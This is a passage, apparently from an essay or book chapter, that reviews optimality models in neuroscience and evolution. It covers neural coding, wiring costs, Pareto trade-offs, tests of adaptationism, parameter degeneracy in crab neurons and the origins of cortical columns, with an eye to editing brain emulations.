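The second application was to 117 rat retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain. The proposed function was predictive coding, in which a cell responds to the difference between the present light and the light predicted from recent experience, so it responds to sudden changes and stays almost silent when nothing changes. The researchers described each cell's response over time with three numbers: the sizes of its two opposing phases and its timescale. The best timescale for this function is as short as possible, which no real cell can achieve, so they took each cell's timescale as given and calculated how well the other two numbers suited that timescale. The normalised utility was 0.85, and still 0.74 when measured against the best response of any shape, without the limit on timescale.

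The same cells had a negative β for another plausible function, giving as much information as possible about the brightness at each moment. A researcher who considered only this function might have concluded that a constraint was holding the cells far below their optimum, when they were performing a different function rather well.

The last application was to the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose nervous system has been mapped in full. Earlier researchers had asked whether its neurons are placed to save wire. According to Młynarski and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2006) could partly predict where the neurons are by minimising the total cost of wiring while keeping muscles and sensors properly connected. Młynarski and colleagues instead calculated how well each neuron's position suited its own connections. For a neuron at position x, the cost is

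Σ nⱼ|x − mⱼ|^ξ

where mⱼ is the position of a muscle, nⱼ is the number of synapses the neuron makes with it, and ξ determines how the cost rises with distance. The choice of ξ can change the prediction. Suppose a neuron makes one synapse with each of three muscles, which are 20%, 30% and 70% of the way along the body. At ξ = 1 the best position is beside the middle muscle, at 30%. At ξ = 2 it is the average of the three, at 40%.

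The researchers estimated ξ and β together from the data. ξ was 1.6 for the 126 neurons connected to muscles and 1.9 for the 86 connected to sensors. The normalised utility was above 0.9 in both cases.

Pérez-Escudero and colleagues (2009) had analysed the connections between neurons and found an exponent of about 0.5, which Młynarski and colleagues confirmed. The exponent makes a large difference for short wires. If a wire as long as the whole body costs 1, a wire 1% as long costs 0.1 at an exponent of 0.5 but less than 0.0002 at 1.9. Młynarski and colleagues conclude that the worm's layout depends more on connections between neurons than on connections with muscles and sensors. That may be right, but it is odd that the cost of a wire should follow a different rule depending on what it connects to. The exponents were inferred from the neurons' positions, not from measurements of what wire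 costs the worm, so they may reflect influences that the model omits.

A score above 0.9 also doesn't mean that the worm has nearly the least wire possible. Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Optimization*, a review of trade-offs in nervous systems, note that shorter wiring is often theoretically possible in both worms and macaques. Suppose random layouts need 100 units of wire on average, the best layout needs 20, and the real one uses 28. The real layout saves 90% of the wire that could be saved, so its normalised utility is 0.9, but it still uses 40% more wire than the best layout.

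### Trade-offs between two functions

The extra wire may be useful for something else, such as speed. A neuron that connects to each of its synapses by a separate, direct branch has short delays but needs a lot of wire. Sharing branches saves wire but makes some of the routes longer. Suppose a neuron could have any of these four shapes:

| Shape | Wire | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 6 |
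| C | 20 | 5 |
| D | 16 | 8 |

Shape D is a poor choice whatever the neuron does, because B has less wire and a shorter delay. A, B and C are Pareto optimal, meaning that no available design improves on any of them in one respect without being worse in another. The set of such designs is called the Pareto front.

A neuron's position on the front shows how much each property must have mattered if selection chose the best available shape. B is the best choice if saving one unit of delay is worth between one and six units of wire. Below that range A is better, and above it C is. A neuron with shape B is a compromise between speed and wire, and C would be better if wire use no longer mattered. But switching an emulated neuron from B to C would reduce its delay by only one unit. Among these four shapes, a neuron with shape C would not give up any speed to save wire.

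Pallasdies and colleagues report that Chandrasekhar and Navlakha (2019) compared real neurons with computer-generated ones and found that neurons from several brain regions and species lie close to the Pareto front for wire and delay. Different types of neuron lie at different points along it. Short delays presumably matter more for types involved in rapid tasks.

Remme and colleagues (2018), also covered in the review, studied brainstem cells that detect when signals from the two ears arrive together. They varied the density of ion channels and the size of the cell's parts in a mathematical model, and compared the results with real cells. The real cells were close to the front for energy and function, at a point where they performed almost as well as possible. They seemed to save energy only where this did not make them worse at detecting coincidences. Pallasdies and colleagues call this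 "function first, energy second". If this interpretation is correct, unlimited energy would do little to improve these cells.

A real design that is not on the front may not be optimal, or the researcher may have left out a property that matters. Shape D, for example, might survive damage better than the others, which would make it Pareto optimal once the researcher included resistance to damage. This hypothesis is reasonable, but like a constraint added to rescue an optimality model, it needs independent evidence, because any design can join the front if we add a property at which it is the best.

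Researchers can also look for trade-offs without a model of how the system works. Suppose each task has one ideal combination of traits, and performance falls equally in every direction away from it. With two tasks, the Pareto-optimal animals should lie on a straight line between the two ideals, because any point off the line is farther from both ideals than some point on it. With three tasks, they should fill a triangle. Gallagher and colleagues (2013) found a triangle when they plotted the speed and direction of *C. elegans*. The triangle's corners matched roaming, dwelling and resting, which might help the worm explore, exploit food and save energy.

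Traits can form these shapes for other reasons, such as a growth process that links two brain parts. Pallasdies and colleagues warn that the usual statistical test can make a correlation caused by growth or shared ancestry look like evidence of optimisation, because it compares the data with shuffled data in which the traits are no longer correlated.

### Inferring the function from the data

In most of this work, researchers state a function and then test how well the brain performs it. They can also work backwards and ask which function and costs would make the observed brain optimal.

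Młynarski and colleagues did a limited version of this with simulated neurons. They defined utility as information minus a penalty, which was the firing rate multiplied by an unknown weight. They then estimated that weight and β together from a population of 64 neurons, and recovered the weight used in the simulation. An emulation project would want to know something close to this about a real trait, but the method worked because they already knew the form of the benefit and the penalty. They warn that the more freely one can adjust the utility function, the easier it is to claim that a system is optimal.

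In *Bayesian efficient coding*, Park and Pillow (2026) say that when a trait's function is to represent something in the world, a researcher must specify how often each stimulus occurs, how neurons turn stimuli into responses, what limits the neurons' resources, and how bad it is to be left with a given uncertainty about the stimulus. They call the last of these the loss function. In earlier theories of efficient coding, the loss was usually a lack of information.

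Which code counts as optimal depends on how error is measured. Suppose three codes represent the same two independent quantities, and the uncertainty that remains about them has standard deviations of 1 and 10 under the first code, 2 and 7 under the second, and 5 and 5 under the third. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the first code preserves the most information, because the product of its standard deviations is lowest (10, against 14 and 25). The second code has the lowest sum (9, against 11 and 10), and the third has the lowest sum of squares (50, against 101 and 53). Each code is optimal by one of these measures, so we could not judge from the code alone how far a brain was from the optimum.

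Park and Pillow also reanalysed Laughlin's fly cells, whose response curve had seemed to maximise information. They considered losses of the form |error|^p. Minimising this loss becomes equivalent to maximising information as p approaches 0, while p = 2 gives squared error. Of the values they tried, p = 1/2 matched best, reducing the typical difference between prediction and measurement from 0.051 to 0.015. Real cells use their middle responses more often than they would if they maximised information, which makes large errors less common.

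Park and Pillow fitted their exponent to only ten points from Laughlin's graph, and an adjustable exponent makes a better fit easier to get. But the result has some independent support. Schaffner and colleagues calculated which response curve would earn an animal the most reward over repeated choices between two options, and got the same exponent without assuming that information mattered. On either account, the constraint is the cell's limited number of distinguishable responses, so someone could be wrong about the utility function and still be right that the response curve is a compromise with that constraint.

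The results were less clear for H1, another fly neuron, which responds to horizontal motion. The best exponent was 5.75 if the researchers assumed a bell-shaped distribution of motion, but 8.5 if they assumed extreme motion was more common, as it is in natural flight. Park and Pillow regard these exponents as descriptions of the recording, not as evidence of what the neuron evolved to do.

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, tried to infer a function without choosing its form in advance. They adapted inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what rewards would explain an agent's actions, and treated each neuron as an agent that can either fire or stay silent. In one simulation, eight neurons received a signal with two possible values, and the network was rewarded for firing exactly two spikes in response to one value and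 six to the other. This rule was hard to guess from the activity, but the method recovered it. The researchers could then predict how the network would adapt if one signal value became rarer or some neurons died.

Chalk and colleagues tested their method only on simulated networks, and for a larger network they had to restrict the form of the reward, because the number of possible states doubles with every added neuron. They also assume that the network is exactly optimal for an unknown function. If a real network is imperfect, their method may therefore infer a function that its flaws appear to serve. Młynarski and colleagues instead assume that the function is known and that the network is only approximately optimal for it.

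A similar problem affects costs, because the only one in their model is a limit on how much information each neuron carries about its inputs. If real neurons fire rarely to save energy, the method would infer that high firing rates bring less reward. It could still predict the network's behaviour in tissue, but it could not distinguish a compromise from a functional optimum. An operator who relied on the inferred reward might preserve the low firing rates in an emulation, believing that they were the network's purpose.

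### Separating benefits from costs

This ambiguity arises even with a single trait. Let x be a neuron's firing rate, and suppose we know that the best rate is 10 but not which benefit and cost make it so. All these pairs would:

| Benefit | Cost | Best x now | Best x if the cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| log x | 0.1x | 10 | 5 |
| log x | 0.005x² | 10 | 7.1 |
| √x | 0.158x | 10 | 2.5 |
| x | 0.05x² | 10 | 5 |

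Doubling the cost and letting the neuron adapt would rule out some of the pairs, whereas measuring x more accurately would not. If the rate fell to 2.5, for example, only the square-root benefit would fit.

If the rate fell to 5, however, both the first pair and the last would fit, and they would give the same best rate however much the cost changed. The best x depends only on the ratio between the extra benefit and the extra cost of raising it, and that ratio is the same for both pairs. But the pairs imply different gains for an emulation. If the cost fell to a tenth of its present value, the best rate would rise to 100 in both cases, while the benefit would double if it was log x and become ten times larger if it was x. Telling the pairs apart would require measuring the benefit or the cost directly, for instance by finding out whether energy use rises with x or with x².

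In one simulation by Chalk and colleagues, changing a constraint helped to distinguish between possible reward functions. They arranged 12 neurons in a ring and rewarded the network when exactly four neighbouring neurons were active. They then inferred the reward under three different assumptions about its form, and all three results fit the true reward reasonably well in the states the network visited. When they increased the penalty for carrying information, two of the inferred rewards predicted the new activity, but the one that depended only on the total number of active neurons did not.

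Park and Pillow's calculations suggest a test for receptive fields. They modelled a population of neurons with a limit on the total strength of its responses. When they tightened the limit, the receptive fields that maximised information kept the same shape, as long as the noise was the same in every neuron and independent between neurons. The receptive fields that minimised other losses changed shape, most of all when the loss penalised large errors heavily.

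Researchers cannot easily change how tightly energy or space constrains a living brain and then wait for it to evolve. Rast and Drugowitsch (2020), in *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes*, propose changing the stimuli instead, because some sensory neurons adapt quickly. Their method applies to stimuli that vary along one dimension, such as speed. It assumes that the neurons reach the best code for each new set of stimuli, that the code's benefit depends on how well their activity distinguishes similar stimuli, and that its penalty depends on the activity itself.

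The experimenter first presents all stimuli equally often and measures how often each level of activity occurs, using a scale on which equal steps are equally easy to distinguish. If activity carries no penalty, all levels should be equally common, whatever the benefit function is. If some levels are rarer, there is a constraint.

To find the cost of each level, the experimenter then changes the stimuli so that their distribution matches that of the activity, lets the neurons adapt, and repeats this until the two distributions stay the same. At that point the neurons distinguish all stimuli equally well, so the form of the benefit function no longer affects the result. The frequency of each level is proportional to

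exp(−λC)

where C is the cost of that level and λ is its price. If one level occurs half as often as another, for instance, λC is higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Once the experimenter knows the costs, the responses to the original, equally common stimuli reveal the benefit function. Rast and Drugowitsch worked this out mathematically and used simulated data to show that the necessary measurements are feasible, so it remains a proposal for an experiment.

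Rast and Drugowitsch also derived a test for one benefit function. If the frequency of each activity level stays the same however the experimenter changes the distribution of stimuli, the benefit is logarithmic, which approximates maximising information. They apply this test to the H1 neuron in flies. When the speeds a fly sees become more variable, the neuron's response curve stretches to match, and the frequencies of its activity levels stay the same. They take this as evidence that H1 maximises information. By contrast, Park and Pillow's exponents of 5.75 and 8.5 are far from 0, the value that would correspond to maximising information.

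I don't think these results conflict, because stretching the distribution is too weak a test. If the loss is any power of the error, doubling every speed multiplies the loss by a constant, so the best code for the new speeds is the old code stretched. A neuron that minimised |error|^5.75 would therefore stretch its code in the same way as one that maximised information. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need to change the distribution's shape, perhaps by replacing one common speed with two.

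Even a successful experiment of this kind would measure how strongly the neurons' behavior is geared to saving energy, which may not match how much they need to save now. If evolution built a bias toward low firing rates into the way neurons adapt, an emulation that copied this process would keep avoiding high rates even when energy was no longer limited, and the experiment would give the same result in the emulation as in the animal.

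## What does variation between individuals reveal?

An optimality model can predict a population's average correctly and still be wrong about every animal in it. Suppose the best thickness for some axon is 0.7 micrometres. If half the animals have axons of 0.5 micrometres and the other half 0.9, the average is perfect and no animal is optimal. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, argued that nobody should call a trait optimal without measuring individuals. They separated three claims about a trait, each stronger than the one before:

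1. Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
2. Natural selection was an important cause of its evolution.
3. Natural selection is a sufficient explanation of its evolution, and the trait is locally optimal.

A gene variant can be advantageous even when selection has little effect on whether it spreads. Suppose a variant has an advantage s of 0.001 in a population of N animals. When 2Ns is much less than 1, as it is with 50 animals, chance overwhelms selection. When 2Ns is much more than 1, as it is with 50,000, selection is important. With 500 animals, 2Ns equals 1, and both selection and chance affect what happens.

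Selection can also be important without making everyone optimal. In parts of Africa, people with one copy of each variant of the sickle-cell gene do best, but on average half the children of two such parents inherit two copies of the same variant. Selection keeps both variants in the population, but it can't give everyone the best combination.

A trait is "locally optimal" if it is better than the alternatives open to that kind of animal. Elephants might escape predators more easily if they could fly, but their legs can still be locally optimal because flight isn't an option for them. A locally optimal trait may therefore still be a compromise with limits on energy or space.

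### Testing individuals

Orzack and Sober's test has two parts. The first is to check whether the measurements fit the model's predictions by a standard chosen in advance, such as whether the 95% confidence interval for the average includes the predicted value. They wanted a standard because biologists had described the same data on wasp sex ratios as anything from "incredible precision" to "a great deal of scatter". The second is to measure each individual repeatedly and check whether individuals differ in how well they fit the model. If selection had been free to produce the best value, animals with worse values should have almost disappeared, so persistent differences between individuals suggest that something constrained selection.

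Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that met these requirements. One concerned digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In a New Hampshire population, the proportions of digging and entering matched the model's prediction. The same proportions could have arisen if some females always dug and others always entered, but the females did not differ significantly in how often they did each. They concluded that the third claim was reasonable for this population, though the same model failed in Michigan.

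The New Hampshire result is weaker than it sounds, because a female makes only about a dozen of these decisions in her life. If she digs half the time on average, her observed proportion has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a female with a 40% tendency to dig would be hard to distinguish from one with a 60% tendency. Orzack and Sober warn that taking too few measurements makes individuals look alike, which favours the optimality model.

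The other studies used 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each descended from a single female. Orzack had earlier found that this parasitic wasp's sex ratios matched their predicted values poorly. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but some fitted the prediction better than others. This supports the second claim but not the third.

Orzack and Sober suggest several reasons why individuals might differ in this way. The genes that influence the trait may also affect other traits, or the best combination of gene variants may not breed true, as with sickle-cell. Selection may have produced the right mixture in the population without making each individual optimal. Or selection may act on a combination of traits while the model treats one of them separately, a possibility that matters a great deal for neurons.

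### Objections to the test

In *Testing adaptationism*, Brandon and Rausher (1996) replied that Orzack and Sober had defined adaptationism badly. Orzack and Sober used the term for the view that the third claim holds for most traits above the molecular level, which is close to what Godfrey-Smith calls empirical adaptationism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brandon and Rausher objected that local optimality is separate from the importance of selection, so optimality models are the wrong way to test how important selection is. In an essay that Millstein discusses in her review of *Adaptationism and Optimality*, Peter Abrams made the related point that a trait need not be optimal even if selection is the most important force acting on it.

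Brandon and Rausher also complained that the test doesn't specify how far back in time a model should start. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, explains why this matters. Suppose a population has three variants of a trait, and the best one disappears by chance while it is still rare. Selection then spreads the second-best variant to every animal. Selection is sufficient to explain this outcome in a model that starts after the loss, but not in one that starts earlier. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting from the time when all the relevant variants existed.

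Zhang accepts this for a single trait but argues that it makes the results impossible to pool. One study might cover bacteria that evolved a new way of feeding in a laboratory in 2003, and another the eyesight of a deep-sea fish over 200 million years. Orzack and Sober would count each as one result. It is also impossible to draw a fair sample of traits, because no complete list exists and biologists decide which ones to study. Orzack and Sober thought that 40 or 50 suitable studies might settle the question, perhaps within ten years. Zhang notes that 28 years later nobody had done the project.

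These last objections don't affect an emulation project much, because its operator wants to know about particular parameters rather than evolution in general. The objection about time is more relevant. If chance eliminated a better version of some ion channel, a model that starts after the loss will show that the surviving version is the best available, even though an operator could restore the better one.

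Orzack and Sober's comparison between models has another problem. A model that adds drift, mutation or genetic constraints to selection usually has more adjustable parameters than one with selection alone, so it may fit better merely because it can fit chance variation in the data. Godfrey-Smith suggests also comparing models of equal complexity, which would show whether a modeller gains more from describing selection in greater detail or from adding other factors.

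Selection can maintain two types in a population if each does better when it is rare. Orzack and Sober count this against adaptationism because the individuals aren't all optimal, but Godfrey-Smith does not, because selection still explains the outcome. Under either definition of adaptationism, it would matter to someone copying a particular brain which type that brain belonged to.

### How much variation does selection allow?

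Adolf Seilacher's clams had suggested that patterns with a function vary less between individuals than patterns without one. The usual reason is stabilising selection, which is selection against individuals on either side of an intermediate value. A common formula for it is

W(z) = exp[−(z − θ)²/2ω²]

where z is an individual's trait value, θ is the best value and W is fitness compared with an individual at θ. The larger ω² is, the flatter the peak and the weaker the selection.

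If trait values have a bell-shaped distribution around θ with variance σ², the population's average fitness is

√[ω²/(ω² + σ²)]

With a variance of 1 and ω² = 20, average fitness is √(20/21), or 0.976, of the maximum, a loss of 2.4%. The loss is 2.5% for an individual one standard deviation from θ and 20% for one who is three standard deviations away. A gene that gave all its carriers exactly the best value would have an advantage of about 2.5%, far more than the 0.1% in Bostrom and colleagues' example of slow evolution. So selection can act quite strongly on a trait that varies a good deal.

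Selection of this strength would also be hard to detect, because it reduces the variance only from 1 to 0.95 within a generation. A biologist comparing random samples taken before and after selection would need almost 7,000 animals in each sample to detect the change.

Wide variation may mean that selection is weak. At ω² = 200, a variance of 1 lowers the population's average fitness by only 0.25%. But a steady supply of mutations can maintain the same variance under stronger selection. In the simplest case, where offspring copy one parent's value except for new mutations, the variance stays at 1 if mutations add about 0.005 to it each generation when ω² is 200, or about 0.048 when ω² is 20. Measuring the variance alone therefore can't distinguish weak selection from stronger selection with more mutation.

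Selection may also have changed recently. If it has only just become stronger, the population will still have much of its old variation. If the environment has changed and moved the optimum, θ, the average may not have reached it yet. Suppose θ moves by two standard deviations, half the variance is heritable, and ω² is 20. The average then moves about 2.4% of the remaining distance each generation, so it would take 29 generations to get halfway, or roughly 700 years for humans.

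Individuals may also differ because each has adjusted to its own circumstances, which biologists call plasticity. Animals locate a sound partly by comparing when it reaches each ear, so the best delays in the brain depend on the width of the head. If every animal's delays suited its own head, the delays could have a variance of 1 between animals without any loss of fitness. Giving every animal the average delay would then reduce average fitness by 2.4%. An emulation project that filled gaps in a brain scan with population averages could likewise replace values that suited the individual with worse ones.

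Selection can also sustain variation, as in Godfrey-Smith's example. Millstein describes Kenneth Halama and David Reznick's survey of such cases, including populations whose members live in different environments, but she points out that it doesn't rule out other explanations for the same populations. How much a trait varies is therefore poor evidence on its own of whether the trait matters. Biologists would also need to know how fitness changes with the trait, how much of the variation is heritable and whether an individual's trait stays the same when its circumstances change.

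### One rhythm from many circuits

The stomatogastric ganglion is a group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Researchers can recognise the same neurons in every animal and record from them in a dish, where they keep producing their normal rhythms. In one of these, the pyloric rhythm, three kinds of neuron fire in a fixed order about once a second.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested how precisely the circuit's parameters have to be set. They simulated a simplified circuit of three model neurons connected by seven synapses. They had five or six versions of each neuron, which gave 150 combinations, and tried each of these with 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths, for a total of more than 20 million circuits. About a fifth produced the three phases in the right order, and about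 2% also matched the rhythms of real lobsters on features such as cycle length and the timing of each burst.

Among the more than 400,000 circuits, about 2 per cent of the 20 million, some had very different synapses and neurons but almost indistinguishable rhythms. This is degeneracy, in which different combinations of parameter values produce the same behaviour. *Cerion* snails similarly have several ways of growing a white, thick, squat shell.

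Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) looked for such differences in real crabs in *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons in different animals*. They measured three potassium currents in the LP neuron, of which each crab has only one, and the messenger RNA used to make the channels. Both varied two- to fourfold between crabs. Measurement error could produce some of this spread, but it would not explain why the currents and the RNA rose and fell together for some of the channels. They also compared two neurons of another type, PD, within the same crab. For some channels, the two had similar amounts of RNA even though the amounts differed between crabs. These are the sort of repeated measurements that Orzack and Sober wanted, and they indicate that the differences between individuals are real.

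The crabs fail the second part of Orzack and Sober's test if the trait is a single potassium conductance, but they might pass if the trait is the rhythm. Selection would then act on a combination that includes the conductance, so variation in the conductance would not be evidence that selection does not affect it.

The simulations also show that the parameters matter. Many combinations match the real rhythm, but over the ranges that Prinz and colleagues tried, 98% of the circuits didn't.

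### Stiff and sloppy directions

Suppose a neuron works properly only if one conductance is half as large as another. Three crabs might have these values, in arbitrary units:

| Crab | First conductance | Second conductance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

Each conductance varies threefold, so a researcher who measured the two in different animals would think that both could change freely. An operator emulating crab A might then raise the first conductance from 1 to 3 and leave the second at 2. Both values are normal, but the ratio of the first to the second would be 1.5, three times what the neuron needs.

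Modellers describe such cases in terms of stiff and sloppy directions. A small change in a stiff direction greatly alters a model's behaviour, whereas even a large change in a sloppy direction has little effect. Let a and b be the changes in the natural logarithms of the two conductances, and suppose the resulting error in the neuron's behaviour is

E = 100(a − b)² + 0.01(a + b)²

The first term depends on the ratio and the second on the overall size. Tripling both conductances keeps the ratio the same and gives an error of about 0.05, while tripling only one gives an error of about 121, or 2,500 times as much. The sloppy direction is a combination of the two parameters, so neither parameter is sloppy by itself.

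This pattern seems to be common in biological models. Gutenkunst and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found a wide range of stiff and sloppy directions in all 17 models they examined. Most of those models describe chemical processes in cells, so they don't show how many sloppy directions a brain has. But a brain model with far more parameters will probably have some.

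Averaging across individuals can also fail. Suppose the product of two conductances has to be 9, and three animals have the pairs 1 and 9, 3 and 3, and 9 and 1. The average of each conductance is 4.3, which gives a product of almost 19. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch and colleagues (2002) showed that a model neuron with average conductances could behave differently from the models that were averaged.

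### Measurements that would expose a hidden link

The simplest remedy is to measure both conductances in the same neuron. If the logarithms of the conductances each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the logarithm of their ratio has a variance of only 0.02. Pairing the first conductance from one animal with the second from another would raise that variance to 2. Measurement errors can hide much of this hundredfold difference. If errors add 0.25 to the variance of each measurement, the apparent correlation falls to 0.79 and the apparent variance of the log ratio rises to 0.52.

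Links between many parameters are harder to find. If ten conductances vary equally but must add up to the same total, any two of them have a correlation of only −0.11. A researcher who looked at one pair at a time would need more than 300 animals to detect that, and might still dismiss it as unimportant. A better method is to look for combinations of all ten that vary unusually little.

A scan of one brain, however detailed, shows only that brain's combination of properties. Neurons of the same type within that brain could provide more combinations if they vary enough, but the similarity between PD neurons suggests that they may not always do so.

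Circuits that look alike under ordinary conditions may have different limits, which challenges such as heat can reveal. A crab's body is about as warm as the surrounding water, and its ion channels work faster when they are warmer, though some speed up more than others. Suppose warming a neuron by 10°C doubles the effect of one current and triples that of another. Their ratio changes by a factor of 1.5, so a combination that works in cold water may fail in warm water. *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (Tang et al., 2010) reports that warming crab ganglia from 7 to 23°C made the rhythm about four times faster, but each neuron still fired at almost the same point in the cycle. In later experiments above that range, the rhythm broke down, and it did so differently in different animals.

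Human brains stay at nearly the same temperature, and an emulation would have no temperature unless its model included one. But the emulation's neurons might still have to work during excitement, drowsiness and unfamiliar tasks. An operator who tested an edit only under resting conditions could miss a failure in one of these other conditions.

### Natural variation, experiments and breeding

A correlation between two conductances doesn't show that the neuron needs them to be correlated. One growth process might regulate both, as with brain parts that change together across species. An experiment can help to find out whether it does.

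In *Activity-Independent Homeostasis in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, MacLean and colleagues (2003) injected lobster neurons with RNA for a potassium channel. The potassium current increased, but the neurons' firing barely changed, because an opposing current increased as well. They then injected RNA for a defective version of the channel that carried no current. The opposing current still increased, even though there was no extra potassium current to oppose. So the cells seem to link the two currents directly, rather than adjusting one in response to changes in firing.

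In the first result, the living neuron changed another current along with its potassium current. An emulation that copied the neuron's conductances but not the process that regulates them would not make this correction, so the result could easily mislead someone editing an emulation into thinking that the potassium current can change on its own without harm. Researchers can use a dynamic clamp to see what happens without the correction. A computer reads a living neuron's voltage and injects the current that an extra conductance would produce, which takes effect before the cell has had time to make new channels.

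Natural variation has advantages over such experiments. A wild crab's combination of conductances has kept it alive through changes of temperature, food and season, while an experiment may last only a few hours. However, crabs with combinations that failed may have died before anyone could measure them, so measuring the survivors reveals little about how close they are to failure. Natural variation also can't show what would happen outside the range that development produces.

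Artificial selection shows whether a trait can change over generations and which other traits change with it, as in the guppies bred for a larger telencephalon. But each generation grows a new brain, whose other parameters can adjust during development, and breeders keep only the animals that survive and reproduce. A successful breeding experiment is therefore good evidence that a brain with the new value can work, but weaker evidence that an adult brain would work if someone changed only that value. The dynamic clamp is the closest comparison for such a change, because it also alters one parameter in a circuit that developed around the old value.

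## Are cortical columns functional or by-products of growth?

Cortical columns, vertical groups of neurons that respond to similar things, are a well-known candidate for a spandrel in the brain. Vernon Mountcastle discovered them in the 1950s. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how he lowered an electrode straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch and found that nearly all the cells along its path responded to the same kind of touch in the same area of skin. When he inserted the electrode at an angle, the area of skin shifted gradually. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found columns in the visual cortex, and in 1981 they received a Nobel Prize for this work. By then, many researchers thought the column was the basic unit of the whole cortex.

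Purves and colleagues argued in 1992 that columns were "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation" (quoted in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids*). Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column*, reviewed fifty years of research on columns and concluded that "the column may have no function". Swindale and Goodhill (2022), in *Cortical Maps*, still listed this among the field's unanswered questions.

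### Eye preference and orientation

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, respond more strongly to one eye than to the other. In macaques, neurons that respond more to the same eye form stripes about 400 micrometres wide, called ocular dominance columns, according to *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species*. Researchers at first presumed that these columns were related to stereoscopic vision, the perception of depth from the small differences between the two eyes' views.

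Neurons in V1 also prefer edges at a particular angle, which Hubel and Wiesel discovered in cats in 1958. In cats and primates, the preferred angle changes smoothly across most of the cortical surface, forming an orientation map. *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* describes pinwheels, which are points in this map around which columns for different angles are arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Rodent neurons also prefer particular angles, but neurons with different preferences are mixed together.

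Evidence about one kind of column may not apply to another. Haueis (2020), in *The Death of the Cortical Column*, argues that "column" refers to several different structures, none of which is the basic unit of the cortex. Some don't have clear edges. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* discusses the minicolumn, a narrow vertical band of cells that Mountcastle thought was more strongly connected internally than to its surroundings. In an example from the cat's V1, 90% of the synapses were with neurons more than 100 micrometres from the minicolumn. As with the chin, selection may never have shaped a column like this as a unit.

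### Which animals have maps?

Kaschube and colleagues (2010) compared orientation maps in tree shrews, ferrets and galagos, which are small primates. They measured the distance between neighbouring columns that prefer the same angle, and counted the pinwheels in a square with sides of that length. *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture* reports that the average counts were almost identical in all three species. *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (I) Symmetry-based Analysis* reports that they were also very close to π (3.14), with a precision of 2%. Later measurements in cats gave 3.09. These animals' lineages separated early in the evolution of placental mammals, so the arrangement probably evolved more than once.

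When separate lineages arrive at the same arrangement, it may be the best one for vision, or their brains may grow by similar rules. The growth explanation has some support, because fairly simple models of self-organisation produce the same pinwheel density if long-range interactions between neurons dominate. Many other growth models give the wrong layout, so matching the observed one is a real test. The successful models can explain the density without assuming that π pinwheels are better for vision than two or four.

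But the rule may not hold for all mammals. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* reports an average pinwheel density of 2.62 in tammar wallabies, with a standard deviation of 0.40 across six measurements. If those measurements are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.2 to 3.0, just below π.

It is also unclear why some animals have no orientation map. The grey squirrel has good spatial vision and a V1 about as large as that of some animals with maps, but *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* reports that neurons with different orientation preferences are intermixed in its V1, as in other rodents. An animal can therefore see fine detail without a map. The size of V1 doesn't explain the difference either, because tree shrews have orientation columns with a V1 of 60 square millimetres, while rabbits have none with a V1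 of 80 square millimetres.

Weigand and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the number of neurons matters instead. In their model, a cortex with more neurons is more likely to organise itself into columns. In *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, Weigand and Cuntz (2018) estimated that each pinwheel has about 30,000 neurons and that animals with room for fewer than about 300 pinwheels have no map. This puts the threshold for a map at roughly nine million neurons. The rabbit doesn't refute this, because a tree shrew would have more neurons than a rabbit if its cortex had over a third more neurons under each square millimetre.

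### Clusters in the mouse

In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) found a spatial pattern of eye preference. The theory based on neuron number had predicted that mice would have no such pattern, because their visual cortex is so small. The researchers showed nine mice moving stripes, one eye at a time, and recorded from an average of 5,804 responsive neurons per mouse in layer 4, where most signals from the eyes arrive. Most neurons preferred the eye on the opposite side of the head, but those that preferred the eye on the same side formed clusters about 160 micrometres across. The clusters continued into the layers above and below.

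Only part of V1 receives signals from both eyes, so the border of that part could have been mistaken for the edge of a cluster. The researchers tested this by swapping the eye preferences of pairs of nearby neurons in their data. The swaps preserved the border but weakened the clusters, so the border could not explain the clusters.

The clusters are less distinct than a macaque's stripes. On a scale from −1 (response only to the eye on the same side) to +1 (response only to the opposite eye), neurons in the clusters averaged −0.07. The mice were under light anaesthesia, which may have strengthened the general preference for the opposite eye. Goltstein and colleagues think it is too early to say whether the clusters are the same structures as in other species.

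The same mice had no orientation map. Tree shrews have an orientation map but no ocular dominance columns, according to *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system*. So the two patterns can occur separately. If the mouse clusters count as ocular dominance columns, the number of neurons can't determine whether an animal has them, since tree shrews have a much larger visual cortex than mice. The number of neurons could still determine whether an animal has an orientation map.

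### How grouping saves wire

Connected neurons need less wire if they are close together, as in the worm's nervous system. Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001) and other theorists used this to explain the maps in visual cortex. If neurons connect mainly with others that have similar preferences, grouping those neurons shortens the connections.

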